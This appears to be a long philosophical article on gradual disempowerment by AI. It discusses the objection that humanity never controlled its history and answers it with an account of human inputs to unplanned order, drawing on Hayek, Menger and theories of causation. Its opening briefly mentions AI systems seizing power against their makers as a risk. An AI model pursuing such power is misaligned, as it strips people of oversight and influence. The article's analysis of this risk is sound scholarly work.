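# Disempowerment as the loss of human inputs to processes that nobody steers

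## The objection that humanity cannot lose control it never had

Gradual disempowerment is the claim that artificial intelligence (AI) could end human influence over economies, states and culture by replacing people step by step, without a sudden takeover. It belongs to the study of existential risks, which are events that could kill humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Most work on AI in that field concerns either people misusing AI systems, for example to make biological weapons, or AI systems seizing power against their makers' wishes. In gradual disempowerment, which requires neither, companies, governments and individuals hand over one task after another because a machine does it better or more cheaply, until people have little influence over what happens.

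Writers on disempowerment often describe the danger as a loss of control. In *What failure looks like* (2019), an early statement of the worry, Paul Christiano wrote that "we ultimately lose any real ability to influence our society's trajectory". The computer scientist David Duvenaud argued in an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin that humans could lose control over the future even if every AI system did exactly what its operators wanted.

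Some critics argue that nobody ever chose the course of history, so humanity has no control over its future to lose to AI. One answer to this incoherence objection, the inputs reply, is that people can lose something more modest than control. Outcomes have so far depended on people's work, thought, consent and wants, and this dependence never required anyone to be in charge.

### The argument for gradual disempowerment

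Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) named the claim and stated it most fully in *Gradual Disempowerment*. The six researchers, including Duvenaud, released the paper in January 2025. In July they published a version titled *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* in the proceedings of the International Conference on Machine Learning.

They use the word "alignment" in a wide sense. Among AI researchers it usually describes an AI system that does what people want. Kulveit and colleagues apply it to markets and governments as well, and mean by it the degree to which any such system satisfies what people want, individually or collectively. They do not claim that existing societies satisfy everyone, and they leave aside whether an aligned society is a just one. Their argument has six steps:

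1. People take part in large societal systems, such as economies and governments, which respond to human action and shape the collective future. These systems are fairly well aligned at present, but nothing in their nature guarantees it.
2. Two things keep them aligned: deliberate human acts, and the systems' reliance on human labour and thinking.
3. If the systems come to rely less on people, both supports weaken, and outcomes may drift away from what people want.
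4. Where the systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than humans do.
5. The systems affect one another, so trouble spreads. A company can use its wealth to influence regulation, for instance, and then use the regulation to get richer.
6. If several systems drift together, people are likely to end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes. At the extreme they could not even secure their own survival.

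The later dispute depends on the second step, which distinguishes explicit from implicit alignment. Explicit alignment consists of deliberate acts such as voting, striking, boycotting a company or giving to charity. Implicit alignment comes from a system's need for human work and cooperation. A government that needs an educated workforce, for example, has a reason to pay for schools even where nobody can vote for them. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that the implicit kind matters more, and they think people overlook it because nobody has ever seen a society without it. Explicit alignment can also depend on implicit alignment, since a strike has force only while the employer needs the strikers.

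The paper by Kulveit and colleagues sometimes refers to a "loss of control of our own civilization", but more often to a loss of influence. The incoherence objection is aimed at the first phrase, and much of the dispute is over whether it also applies to the second.

### Nobody chose farming

In a short note on the Effective Altruism Forum, Ben Garfinkel finds it unclear what humanity would be losing if it lost control of its future. He points out that nobody ten thousand years ago decided that settled farming would displace hunting and gathering. Nor did anyone decide that complex states would arise, that slavery would become common, that disease would take off or that social hierarchies would harden. The modern world came about in much the same way, without anyone choosing it or even understanding it very well. He concludes that as long as competition is strong, or random drift is large,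 no generation really gets to choose the future, though he allows that a few groups, such as the early Christians, have had an important and fairly lasting influence.

Farming is the standard example, and Guive Assadi, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper that Garfinkel supervised, goes through it in more detail. Farming yields more food from a given piece of land than foraging does. Farming societies could therefore support larger populations than bands of hunter-gatherers, and when growing numbers led the two to fight over land, the farmers tended to win. Hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. After thousands of years of this, nearly everyone in the world lived by agriculture. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease, so most people would probably not have picked this path had they been able to pick. They were not able to, since Stone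 Age people had no means of coordinating across the globe. Jared Diamond, a popular writer on early history, called the change "the worst mistake in the history of the human race". Assadi answers that it was not really a mistake, since no one made the decision. (Assadi offers the story of competition between farmers and foragers as a plausible reading of the evidence, and no more than that.)

Assadi calls a future of this kind an evolutionary future, one in which competition carries the world "in a direction that almost no one would have chosen". A future is evolutionary if its course differs persistently and significantly from the one that the dominant actors before the competition would have set, had they been able to set it deliberately. A compromise that leaves every party somewhat dissatisfied does not qualify if the dominant actors could have agreed to it as a bargain. Nor does competition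 that somebody set up for a purpose, as when a country has its politicians compete for votes. The definition involves no value judgement, so an evolutionary future need not be bad.

Assadi accepts that deliberate choice has played some part in the recent past. Many countries restrict nuclear power more heavily than fossil fuels, even though this probably makes them less competitive economically, and some constitutions and religions still reflect early decisions. Assadi attributes this freedom to living standards far above subsistence and to technology that changes so quickly that competition has little time to weed out inefficient institutions. The freedom may not last, in Assadi's view, because growth and technical change may both slow down. But Assadi also thinks that advanced AI might finally allow humanity to choose its future, and *On the emergence of history's reins* makes a similar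 suggestion.

### Technology without a designer

Edward Lee (2021), in *Are We Losing Control?*, reaches the objection through his experience in engineering. He had written software for forty years, and for most of that time he thought of his programs as his own creations. He came to see this as an illusion, a bit like taking credit for a bag of groceries while forgetting the centuries of work behind the car, the farms and the shop. He calls the general mistake "digital creationism", the belief that every feature of a technology results from somebody's intentional decision.

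Lee proposes a Darwinian picture instead. Engineers supply mutations, but their tools, programming languages and existing code shape the result more than their deliberate decisions do. Whether a product succeeds depends at least as much on the surrounding culture as on its design. Lee borrows an illustration from the French philosopher Alain, who wrote about how boatbuilders in Brittany copy existing fishing boats. A badly made boat sinks after a voyage or two, so nobody copies it, and one could say that the sea itself fashions the boats. Lee suggests that, by the same reasoning, teenagers may have done more than software engineers to fashion Facebook.

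He also doubts that the usual question about control makes much sense. If "we" means all 7.8 billion people then alive, he finds it absurd to think they could jointly control anything. And if control means something like steering a car, he argues, the road map changes with every turn the driver takes. He concludes, "We never had control, and we can't lose what we don't have." He does not recommend giving up, because laws, incentives and public education can gently nudge the process onto a different course.

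### What the objection assumes

To steer an outcome is to have an aim for it, to act on that aim, and to correct course when the outcome departs from it. With that word in hand, the incoherence objection can take the form of a short argument:

1. Nobody can lose what they never had.
2. Steering is the only kind of influence over the future that humanity could lose.
3. Humanity has never steered its future.
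4. Therefore humanity cannot lose its influence over the future.

The spread of farming and the evolution of software both support premise 3, but neither supports premise 2, and Garfinkel, Assadi and Lee do not argue for it. Without premise 2, the argument shows only that humanity cannot lose its steering of the future. That is a reason to reject the phrase, but it leaves open whether there is some other loss that the phrase described badly.

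Garfinkel seems content to make a smaller point about how to frame the concern, which he says he is arguing "somewhat pedantically." He thinks that AI could turn out much worse by present-day values than farming did by the values of hunter-gatherers. But he wants to separate the question of whether the outcome will be worse from the question of whether people will have less freedom to choose it. He therefore offers three more precise worries to replace the worry about lost control.

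One worry is that even the most powerful individuals might have unusually little influence over their own lives and the world around them. Garfinkel gives the example of the film *The Matrix*, in which machines keep people captive inside a simulated world. The captives may have almost as much power over the distant future as hunter-gatherers had twenty thousand years ago, but they clearly have far less say in how they live. Another worry is that future people might be unusually dissatisfied with their world, with more of their preferences unfulfilled than people had in the past. A third is that humanity may have a rare opportunity to take control, by coordinating closely and then locking certain things in, and may miss it. Garfinkel adds that missing it would be bad only if the generation with the opportunity would have chosen a better future than the one that arrives by default.

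He notes that all three could happen even if AI systems behave roughly as their users intend. He compares this to the Baruch Plan, the 1946 American proposal for international control of nuclear weapons. The plan failed because of politics, and the bomb's design had little to do with it.

The worry about a missed opportunity suggests one way around the objection. A commenter on Garfinkel's note observed that humanity might lose the *potential* to control its future without ever having had actual control. This is coherent, but the loss is then only as large as the chance that people would one day have steered. Someone could also dispute premise 3 by counting lasting constitutions, or Lee's nudges, as steering on a small scale. Defenders of the inputs reply instead grant premise 3, at least for the sake of argument, and deny premise 2.

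### The inputs reply

According to the inputs reply, humanity could lose the dependence of outcomes on human inputs. An outcome depends on an input if changing the input would have changed the outcome. Human inputs are people's labour, thinking, consent and wants, insofar as these enter the processes that produce social outcomes.

Kulveit and colleagues use a cup of coffee to show how labour enters a process that nobody steers. Farmers, agricultural scientists, transport workers and baristas, most of them working for their own benefit, together make it possible for customers to reliably buy one. Thinking enters when a benefits clerk works out how a general rule applies to the person at the counter. Consent enters when a shopkeeper declares her takings honestly even though an inspector is unlikely to check. Wants enter when a café's customers switch from coffee to tea and the café soon orders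 less coffee.

Under the qualification "insofar as they enter", a wish that a person never voices or acts on is not an input, however strong it is. A pensioner who does no paid work may still supply wants by spending money. A single act can also supply more than one input. For example, a voter expresses a want and, by taking part, may also lend some consent to whoever wins.

None of these people has an aim for the coffee trade or the tax system as a whole, and none of them corrects its course, but the outcome may still depend on them. Lee writes that if Facebook's users had been happy to pay for social networking, an entirely different software design might have emerged. The users were not steering the design, and most of them probably never thought about it. Lee uses Facebook and the Breton boats to make the same point, that no designer is in charge, but the inputs reply relies on a difference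 between them. Human wants helped select Facebook's design, whereas the sea would have sunk the bad boats whatever anybody wanted.

The reply as a whole consists of four premises:

1. Outcomes can depend on people without anyone steering them.
2. Outcomes in economies, states and cultures have depended on people in this way.
3. AI would remove that dependence in a way that earlier changes did not.
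4. Losing it would be bad.

Premise 1, if true, is enough by itself to answer the charge of incoherence. It would mean that humanity could have had something without steering, and could therefore lose it without ever having steered. That would show that the fear of disempowerment is intelligible, but not that it is justified.

Premise 2 is a claim about history, and Kulveit and colleagues defend it even for regimes that seized property, revoked rights and carried out genocide. They argue that these regimes still relied on people, and that this reliance gave people some influence over them and eventually brought down systems that failed to meet basic human needs.

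To support premise 3, they compare AI with earlier machines, which either made workers more productive or took over narrow tasks such as weaving, washing clothes and arithmetic. People moved on to other work. AI may come to compete with people across nearly all thinking tasks, including any work they would otherwise move on to. A critic could accept premises 1 and 2 and still regard AI as another upheaval like the earlier ones, in which some people lose influence and others gain it.

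Premise 4 is a value judgement. Garfinkel's distinction between freedom to choose and quality of outcome bears on it, because people might be satisfied with a world that no longer depended on them. Kulveit and colleagues would still count that world as an enormous loss. They write that even if life never became worse than it is now, humanity would have lost the ability to direct economic resources toward ends of its own choosing. That ability sounds much like steering, so anyone who has granted that humanity never steered will have to explain what else it could mean.

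## Unplanned order as the product of human choices

The first premise of the inputs reply is that outcomes can depend on people without anyone steering them. Long before anyone worried about AI, philosophers and economists used this idea to explain how laws, money and markets could have arisen without being planned. Later writers called the result spontaneous order, meaning a stable social pattern that many people's actions produce without anyone designing it.

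### Ferguson and Smith on unintended results

The Scottish philosopher Adam Ferguson distrusted stories in which a wise founder gives a nation its laws. In *An Essay on the History of Civil Society* (1767), he wrote that nations stumble upon their institutions, which are "the result of human action, but not the execution of any human design". He thought people mostly act to remove an inconvenience or gain an immediate advantage. The first man to claim a field and leave it to his heirs did not realize he was laying the foundation of civil law. Grand plans rarely succeed, because anyone who makes plans for other people is opposed by everyone who has plans of their own.

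Tradition credited Romulus with founding the Roman state and Lycurgus with giving Sparta its laws. Ferguson suspected that both men only took a leading part among people who already leaned toward the same institutions, and that later generations named them as the inventors of practices already in use. He thought no authority could have carried out such a plan against what people of the time were disposed to accept. He therefore attributed little of the influence to the founder and much of it to ordinary people, although none of them had a plan for the state either.

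Adam Smith added the claim that unplanned results can benefit society. A passage on trade and home industry in *Wealth of Nations* (1776) describes a man who invests at home because it is safer and picks the most valuable line of business because he wants the profit. An "invisible hand" leads him to raise the revenue of the whole society without intending or knowing it. Smith was more careful than many who have borrowed the phrase, writing only that a man pursuing his own interest "frequently" serves society better than when he means to serve it.

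### How money could arise without a decision

The Austrian economist Carl Menger traced money from its beginning to its finished form, which neither Ferguson nor Smith does for any institution in these passages. He was puzzled that people everywhere give up useful goods for little metal disks that seem to have no use. In *On the Origins of Money* (1892), he objected to the answer, given by thinkers since Plato and Aristotle, that a law or a general agreement made the disks into money. A decision that important would have had to happen in a great many places, he argued, and no trustworthy record of one survives.

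Menger starts from barter. Suppose that A wants something B owns, B wants something C owns, and C wants something A owns. All three would gain from a swap, but no two of them can make a deal, so usually no trade takes place. Trade can still happen because goods differ in what Menger calls saleableness, the ease with which an owner can sell a good, at any convenient time, for about what it currently costs to buy. Someone with corn or cotton can sell any quantity and lose at most a few pence on the total, while someone who must sell astronomical instruments or Sanskrit writings at once may lose a great deal.

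An instrument maker may need grain in a market where no farmer needs an instrument. If someone offers him cattle for one, the trade brings him closer to his grain even though he has no use for cattle, because many more people will accept cattle than instruments. Menger stresses that this is true whether or not anybody else behaves the same way, so the process needs no agreement to begin. A few shrewd traders start to accept highly saleable goods to trade on, and others notice that they do well and copy them. The added demand from people who have no use for the goods themselves makes them more saleable still, which gives the next trader a stronger reason to accept them. Eventually everyone accepts one or two goods in exchange for anything. In the more advanced economies these were the precious metals, since people everywhere wanted them and they were scarce, durable, divisible and cost little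 to transport relative to their value.

Governments later struck coins, guaranteed their weight and fineness, and set legal standards. Menger regards these measures as improvements to money, which already existed.

The anthropologist David Graeber argued that the historical evidence has overturned Menger's account of how money emerged from barter. In a reply on Mises Wire, a free-market site, Robert Murphy answers that Menger's theory need not predict a long age of barter, because money can appear very fast. He cites a prisoner-of-war camp and a Halloween "economy" in one family's dining room, where a currency emerged in about fifteen minutes. These examples are weak evidence about the Stone Age, since the prisoners and the family had used money all their lives. But premise 1 concerns only what is possible. If Menger's steps could lead from barter to money, then a major institution could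 arise from people's wants and judgements without anyone planning it. Premise 2 is about what actually happened, so it needs stronger historical evidence.

### What the price of tin passes on

Once money exists, goods have prices, and Friedrich Hayek, an economist of Menger's school, thought that prices let an economy use knowledge that no authority could gather. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he argued against central planning, the direction of a whole economy by one plan, because the knowledge that a plan would need never exists in one place. Much of it is knowledge of particular circumstances. A shipper knows which steamers are about to sail half empty, and an estate agent knows which houses are free this week. A central office could not collect such facts as statistics, because statistics lump together things whose small differences matter.

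Hayek uses tin as an example. Suppose that a new use for tin appears somewhere in the world, or that one of its sources disappears. Either way, tin becomes scarcer and its price rises. The people who use tin do not need to know which happened. They only need to notice the higher price and use less. Hayek compares them to an engineer who watches the hands of a few dials. A few people who know of the new demand directly will move tin toward it, others will fill the gap this leaves, and the effect will spread to tin's substitutes, the substitutes for those substitutes, and everything made from any of them. A canning firm might switch to glass, for instance, and so make bottles more expensive for a brewer who never hears about tin. Tens of thousands of people end up using less tin without anyone ordering them to, and perhaps only a handful know why.

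Two of the human inputs, thinking and wants, are easy to see here. The canning firm has to work out that glass would do instead of tin. Tin moves to the new use because somebody wants the product enough to pay for it, and it leaves the old uses where people mind its absence least.

Hayek later argued in *The Results of Human Action but not of Human Design* (1967) that people find such outcomes hard to describe because European thought has kept the Greek division of everything into the natural and the artificial. Ferguson's phrase names what falls between the two. In a 1964 essay, presented in the Online Library of Liberty's *The Best of the OLL #18*, Hayek placed language, morals, law, writing and money in this middle category. People who raise the incoherence objection seem to rely on the old division. They are right that humanity did not design its history, but they then treat that history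 as something that merely happened to people, like the weather.

### Engels and Tolstoy

Friedrich Engels, who wrote *The Communist Manifesto* with Karl Marx and had no wish to defend markets, described history in nearly the same way. In *Engels to J. Bloch*, a letter of September 1890, he writes that each person's will is obstructed by everyone else's, and "what emerges is something that no one willed." He adds that it would be wrong to infer that individual wills count for nothing, since each contributes to the result and "is to this extent included in it."

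His model is the parallelogram of forces from mechanics. Suppose one person pulls a cart east with a force of 3 and another pulls it north with a force of 4. The cart moves off to the north-east, with a combined force of 5, in a direction that neither of them chose. If the first person lets go, it moves due north. With any number of people the result is the sum of all the pulls,

R = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ,

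and if one person's pull changes by some amount, R changes by exactly that amount, however many others are pulling. In this model an outcome that nobody wanted depends on every single will. It is only a model, of course, and many social outcomes do not add up so smoothly.

Engels also says that economic conditions are "ultimately decisive", and that the economic movement finally asserts itself as necessary through all the accidents of history. If it would have done so whatever people willed, their wills are part of the process but make little difference to its outcome. He also says that particular conditions of life make each will what it is. Hayek faced a version of this problem when the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that producers create the wants they satisfy.

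Leo Tolstoy expressed a similar view in *War and Peace* (1869). At the start of the part on Napoleon's invasion of Russia in 1812, he considers a French corporal who is willing to serve a second term. If the corporal and enough others had refused, Napoleon would have had no army and there would have been no war. The corporal's consent was as much a condition of the war as Napoleon's command. Calculus finds a whole by summing infinitely many tiny parts, and Tolstoy suggests that historians should sum the small wills of individuals in the same way. In the second part of the epilogue, he argues that the activity of all the people who take part, rather than a commander's power, moves nations.

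Tolstoy ends the epilogue by arguing that the freedom people feel is an illusion, at least for the purposes of history. The inputs reply is consistent with this, because even if causes outside the corporal's control made him willing to serve, a general refusal would still have prevented the invasion.

### Two kinds of invisible-hand explanation

The American philosopher Robert Nozick later used Smith's phrase to name the general type of explanation these accounts share. *Invisible-Hand Explanations* (Nozick, 1994) defines an invisible-hand explanation as one in which a pattern that looks as though only conscious design could have produced it results from the actions of agents who had no such pattern in mind. Nozick calls the reverse a hidden-hand explanation, in which apparently unrelated events were part of somebody's plan. His examples of invisible-hand explanations include Menger's theory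 of money, but also the evolution of plant and animal traits, which has little to do with human choice.

The Israeli philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit (1997), in *The Invisible Hand And The Cunning Of Reason*, divides invisible-hand explanations into two models, aggregative and evolutionary. An aggregative explanation begins with individuals who have ordinary aims and shows how their separate actions add up to the pattern. Menger's explanation does this, and so does the economist Thomas Schelling's well-known model of housing segregation, which Curren (1987) works through in *Invisible-Hand Explanations Reconsidered*. Seventy people, half of them black and half white, live in a row of houses in random order. Each wants only to avoid being outnumbered, so that people of their own race live in at least five of the nearest nine houses, counting their own and four on each side. Anyone who is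 dissatisfied moves to the nearest place that meets this condition. After two rounds of moves everybody is content, and the row consists of six segregated clusters.

In an evolutionary explanation, a pattern is common because it survived some process of selection, however it began. Curren takes an example from the sociologist Robert Merton. The Hopi, a Native American people, hold ceremonies to bring rain. On this explanation, the ceremonies persist because they regularly bring the group's scattered members together and strengthen their sense of belonging, which helps the society last. Hayek came to explain much of morality this way. He thought that people dislike many of the rules a large commercial society needs, but that groups that followed such rules outlived those that did not.

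Human wants clearly play a role only in aggregative explanations. The people in Schelling's row would have ended up in a different arrangement if they had wanted different neighbours. But a custom that makes everyone miserable could still spread if it also produces many soldiers, because groups without it would lose their wars and disappear until only groups with the custom remained. People act at every stage of this process, yet the custom might have spread just as surely if they had hated it twice as much. The account of how farming displaced foraging is similar.

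The two kinds can overlap, because people's choices sometimes do the selecting. Customers eliminate bakeries that sell bad bread by not buying from them, and a song or a belief can spread because people like it and repeat it. Curren doubts the evolutionary kind in general, and argues that any genuine case in social life would be a special class of aggregative explanation. That would support the inputs reply, since it would trace every such pattern back to what individuals do. Barry, in *The Tradition of Spontaneous Order*, regards such individualism as central to the tradition. Nozick disagrees, at least in principle. He imagines societies acquiring some pattern at random, and then a filter that nobody can explain by reference to individuals removing every society that lacks it.

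Whether an institution that nobody designed depended on what people wanted varies with how it was selected. People's wants played a part where customers, voters or imitators did the selecting, but may have had little influence where famine or conquest determined which institutions survived.

### What the inputs reply can take from the tradition

Premise 1 requires mechanisms by which human choices could produce an outcome that no one intended, and Menger, Hayek and Schelling work out several. In each mechanism, the outcome would have been different if people had chosen differently. Several claims that admirers of spontaneous order often add do not follow from these mechanisms.

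Outcomes that nobody planned are not necessarily good. Nozick calls the notion of an invisible hand "descriptive, not normative", and remarks that some things which can arise this way might better arise through deliberate intervention. Everyone in Schelling's row could have lived happily on an evenly mixed street, but their choices produced segregation. Ullmann-Margalit argues that conservatives who use the invisible hand against liberals and social planners confuse her two models. An aggregative explanation shows that a practice could arise without a planner, while an evolutionary explanation suggests that a practice which lasted must have been useful for something. Someone who confuses the two will conclude that whatever arose unplanned is useful. *Two rhetorical strategies of laissez faire* makes a related criticism of economists who think of society as a whole yet recommend leaving individuals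 alone. To connect the two, they need a "black box", such as evolution or the hand of a deity, that turns private conduct into public benefit.

People's influence over an unplanned order can also be unequal. Menger lists the purchasing power of the people who want a good among the things that make it saleable. He thinks that the precious metals became money partly because the people who most desired them had the most to offer in exchange. The rich therefore had more influence than the poor over what became money. Ferguson remarks that the man who first put himself under a leader was setting an example of permanent subordination, which the greedy and the arrogant would later exploit. Nozick sketches how a ruling class might arise by an invisible hand, without anyone aiming to rule. Wealthy parents send their children to the same schools, the children marry one another, firms recruit from the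 families they know, and eventually the same circle sets up organizations to deal with the government. A defender of the inputs reply can accept all of this, because the reply says only that outcomes have depended on people, not that they have depended on everyone equally.

The third gap is that these mechanisms don't require the choosers to be human. This is the most serious gap for the reply, and the reason its third premise is worth arguing about. Nozick's examples range from shoppers to organisms. As Curren spells out, an aggregative explanation assumes very little about rationality, only that an agent that desires something and believes some act is the best way to get it will normally perform that act. A software agent could satisfy that assumption.

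Hayek's example of a tin shortage illustrates the problem. He thought it very significant that people who use tin need not know why it has become scarce. For the same reason, they need not know who has made it scarce. If automated companies began to buy tin for their own purposes, the price would rise just as it does when people want more tin cans, and human users would economize. Software that bids on a person's instructions is different, because its bids still reflect that person's wants. The market would coordinate its participants as well as before, but a shrinking share of the choices it coordinated would be made by people.

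Hayek defines the economic problem in terms of the ends of "members of society", so he was plainly thinking of people. But his main reason for leaving decisions to the "man on the spot" is that this man knows things a central board cannot. That reason supports relying on human judgement only as long as people are the best source of local knowledge. If a machine on the spot had better information, the same reason would favour leaving the decision to the machine.

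### Whether a society could be in control at all

A follower of Hayek can press the incoherence objection harder than Garfinkel, Assadi or Lee do. They mostly argue that humanity has not steered its history, whereas a Hayekian can argue that a society is not the kind of thing that steers. A society has no purposes of its own, and an authority directing its economy would need knowledge that exists only in scattered fragments, including knowledge of how much each person's ends matter to that person. According to *Hayek on the Role of Reason in Human Affairs*, Hayek also pleaded for recognizing limits to the authority and competence of reason. The individual minds that might do the directing are also products of the culture they would direct. From this, the political philosopher John Gray concludes in his exposition of Hayek that social order cannot be the product of anything resembling conscious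 control.

If that is right, fearing that humanity might lose control of its civilization is a bit like fearing that English speakers might lose control of English. Powerful AI could weaken the argument from scattered knowledge by gathering in one place knowledge that no human office could, but this would not affect the rest of the argument.

The inputs reply is compatible with the whole case, however, because it never treats society as an agent. For example, no one has ever controlled English, but it has always depended on its speakers, and words that people found clumsy or useless tended to drop out. If machines came to write and read nearly all English, what people find easy to say might have little effect on how the language changes. English speakers would then have lost much of their influence on the language, even though they never controlled it.

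Hayekians already believe that people can lose influence over an economy they never controlled. Nobody controls an economy before a planner takes it over, so if influence without control were nothing, the planner would have nothing to take from the people in it. Hayek thinks they have a lot to lose. He especially values the extent to which individuals can choose their pursuits and use their own knowledge and skill.

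This also helps interpret Kulveit and colleagues' claim that humanity would lose the ability to direct economic resources toward ends of its own choosing. "Humanity" can mean many people who each direct some resources toward their own ends, as buyers of tin have always done. People could have that ability without anyone steering the economy, and they could lose it. If "humanity" instead means a single agent with a single set of ends, the Hayekian's complaint applies and the claim is confused.

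Losing human inputs to competition from machines may be less unjust than losing them to central planning, but it is still a loss. A Hayekian may feel that the comparison is unfair, because a planner forbids people to act on their own judgement, while competition might leave everyone free to bid for materials such as tin with whatever money they still had.

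## Contributing to an outcome, making a difference to it, and steering it

People use the word "influence" for taking part in a process and for making a difference to its outcome. Someone who bids in a market takes part in it, for example, but the bid may change nothing. People also use the word for deciding what should happen and making sure it does, which is very different. Humanity might lose one of these kinds of influence and keep another, so the inputs reply needs separate names for them.

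Something contributes causally to an outcome if it is part of the process that brought the outcome about. A voter in a landslide contributes to the result, though the result would have been the same without that vote. The inputs reply relies on counterfactual dependence, which means that a different input would have led to a different outcome. Steering also requires an aim and correcting course. A driver who falls asleep with a foot on the pedal makes a great difference to where the car goes, but is not steering it.

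### Being part of the process

In *Causes and Conditions*, Mackie (1965) tries to work out what investigators mean when they say that a short circuit caused a house fire. The short circuit was not necessary, because an overturned oil stove might have set the house alight instead. It was not sufficient either, because it would have done little harm without flammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right place. But the short circuit, the flammable material and the lack of a sprinkler were together enough for a fire, and the other two would not have been enough without the short circuit. Mackie calls such a cause an INUS condition, short for an insufficient but necessary part of an unnecessary but sufficient condition.

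In symbols, let A stand for the short circuit, X for the other conditions that it needed, and Y for every other way in which the fire could have started. The house catches fire if and only if

(A and X) or Y,

and neither A nor X is enough alone. Roughly, A caused the fire if A and X were present and Y was absent. A barista's work is an INUS condition of a customer's cup of coffee in the same way. It needs beans and hot water (X), and a vending machine could have supplied the coffee instead (Y).

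The requirement that Y be absent causes a problem when two sufficient causes occur together. Suppose two bullets from a firing squad pass through a man's heart at the same moment, and either alone would have killed him. Neither bullet meets Mackie's requirements, because the other was also present. Mackie accepted this because he thought people hesitate to call either bullet the cause.

Courts need a definite answer because they have to decide who is liable. The legal theorist Richard Wright proposed a different test, which Beckers (2020) formalizes in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*. NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition contributed to an outcome if it belongs to a set of conditions that actually held, that were together sufficient for the outcome, and that would not have been sufficient without it. The first bullet and the man standing in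 its path form such a set, and so do the second bullet and the man, so both bullets contributed to his death. The NESS test suits social outcomes better than Mackie's account does, because large numbers of people often supply more than an outcome needs.

### Making a difference

Counterfactual dependence is a simpler idea. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001) sets out the theory of the philosopher David Lewis, who held that one event causally depends on another if it would not have happened without the other. He later extended this to chance events, where it is enough that the event would have been much less likely. Lawyers know the basic version as the "but for" test. Beckers calls it "painfully inadequate" as a general definition of causation, because neither bullet in the firing-squad case passes it. People may still have reason to want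 outcomes to depend on them in this way, and to fear losing that dependence.

It is harder to say what "had the input been different" means when the input is something people want. Suppose that a frost ruins the coffee crop and the price of coffee rises. A café's customers develop a taste for tea, and the café orders less coffee. The orders fell as the taste changed, but they might have fallen just as far because of the price. The philosopher James Woodward would settle the matter by imagining an intervention, a change to one factor that leaves the others alone. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains, the intervention must by itself fix what the customers want. It must not affect the orders by any other route or share a cause with them, and it must leave every other influence on the orders, such as the price, as it was. The effect of the customers'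 wants is then a difference:

(orders if they want coffee, in circumstances B) − (orders if they want tea, in circumstances B).

The effect of the same change of taste depends on the circumstances. If the café has a contract to buy a fixed amount of coffee every month, the change may have no effect until the contract runs out.

It also matters which input the imagined intervention changes. A galley stops if its rowers stop, so its progress depends on their labour, but it heads for the same port whatever they want. Likewise, a defender of the inputs reply who shows that an economy would collapse without workers has shown only that it depends on their labour. Some people would regard that as influence, because rowers who can stop the ship can bargain over where it goes. But bargaining gives their wants an effect only if they are able to threaten to stop and someone gives way to the threat.

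### When there are more causes than an outcome needs

Overdetermination occurs when more causes are at work than the outcome needs, so that it would still have happened if any one of them had been absent. The two bullets are an example. In the closely related case of pre-emption, a second cause is ready to produce the outcome but never acts. In a standard example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, two assassins aim at a dictator. One fires and kills him, and the other, seeing this, holds back. The dictator would still have died that day without the first assassin's shot.

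Mackie discusses a case in which Smith and Jones commit a crime for a criminal organization that would have sent other members if they had refused. Smith and Jones still committed the crime, even though it would have happened without them. But anyone who wanted to prevent such crimes would do better to focus on the organization than on Smith or Jones.

The examples so far allow only two answers, that a person made a difference or did not. Chockler and Halpern (2004), in *Responsibility and Blame*, wanted something finer. They compare two elections in which Mr B defeats Mr G, one by 11 votes to 0 and the other by 6 to 5. Each winning vote contributed in both elections, but it seems to matter more in the close one. They therefore define a person's degree of responsibility for an outcome as

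1/(k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on that person's input. A person whose input was no part of the cause has a degree of 0.

In the 6–5 election, Mr B would have lost if any one of his supporters had voted the other way. No other changes are necessary, so k = 0 and each winning voter has a degree of 1. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would first have to switch, bringing the count to 6–5, before each remaining supporter became critical, so k = 5 and each voter has a degree of 1/6. By the same method, each winning voter has a degree of 1/3 in an 8–3 election and 1/501 in a 1,001–0 election. Those who voted for Mr G have a degree of 0 for Mr B's victory.

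These numbers are not shares of a fixed total. Six people had a degree of 1 in the close election, and the eleven degrees in the unanimous one add up to 11/6. Nor do they measure moral responsibility, since Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out what people intended and what else they could have done. The numbers say how far each person was from making a difference once all the votes are known. (How likely a voter is to be critical before anyone knows the other votes is a separate question, which measures of voting power try to answer.)

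The result can also depend on which model describes the situation. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later. In a crude model that records only who threw and whether the bottle broke, both children are causes. In a model that also records whose rock hit the bottle, Suzy is the only cause, and her degree of responsibility is 1/2 while Billy's is 0. The second model is plainly better here, but *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), which restates the theory, warns that there is not necessarily a "right" model. That warning matters more for an economy, where people may disagree about what the model should include.

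### What a group can change when no member can

No single voter could have changed the 11–0 result, but six together could have. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit calls it a mistake to consider only the effects of single acts. In his example, which resembles the firing squad, two people shoot a third at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that the victim would have died anyway, but together they killed him. Parfit concludes that an act that makes no difference by itself can still be wrong if it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm.

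Parfit looks for the smallest group whose members could have prevented the outcome by all acting differently. Without the restriction to the smallest group, a passer-by who did nothing to the victim would count along with the two shooters, because the victim would have lived if all three had acted differently. In the unanimous election, his rule doesn't pick out a single group, since any six of the eleven voters could have changed the result and there are 462 ways to choose six. But every voter belongs to many of these groups. In a simple vote like this one, the Chockler–Halpern number is one divided by the size of the smallest group that includes the voter and could have changed the result.

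The inputs reply needs only group dependence. It is a claim about humanity, or at least about large numbers of people, so it can hold even if one person who gives up coffee affects nobody's harvest. Tolstoy's corporal would not have stopped Napoleon by going home alone. In an election, and probably in many markets, not every individual action changes the result, unlike in Engels's model of forces, where every pull does. A café that orders coffee by the sack may order the same number of sacks if one regular customer switches to tea, but it orders fewer if thirty do.

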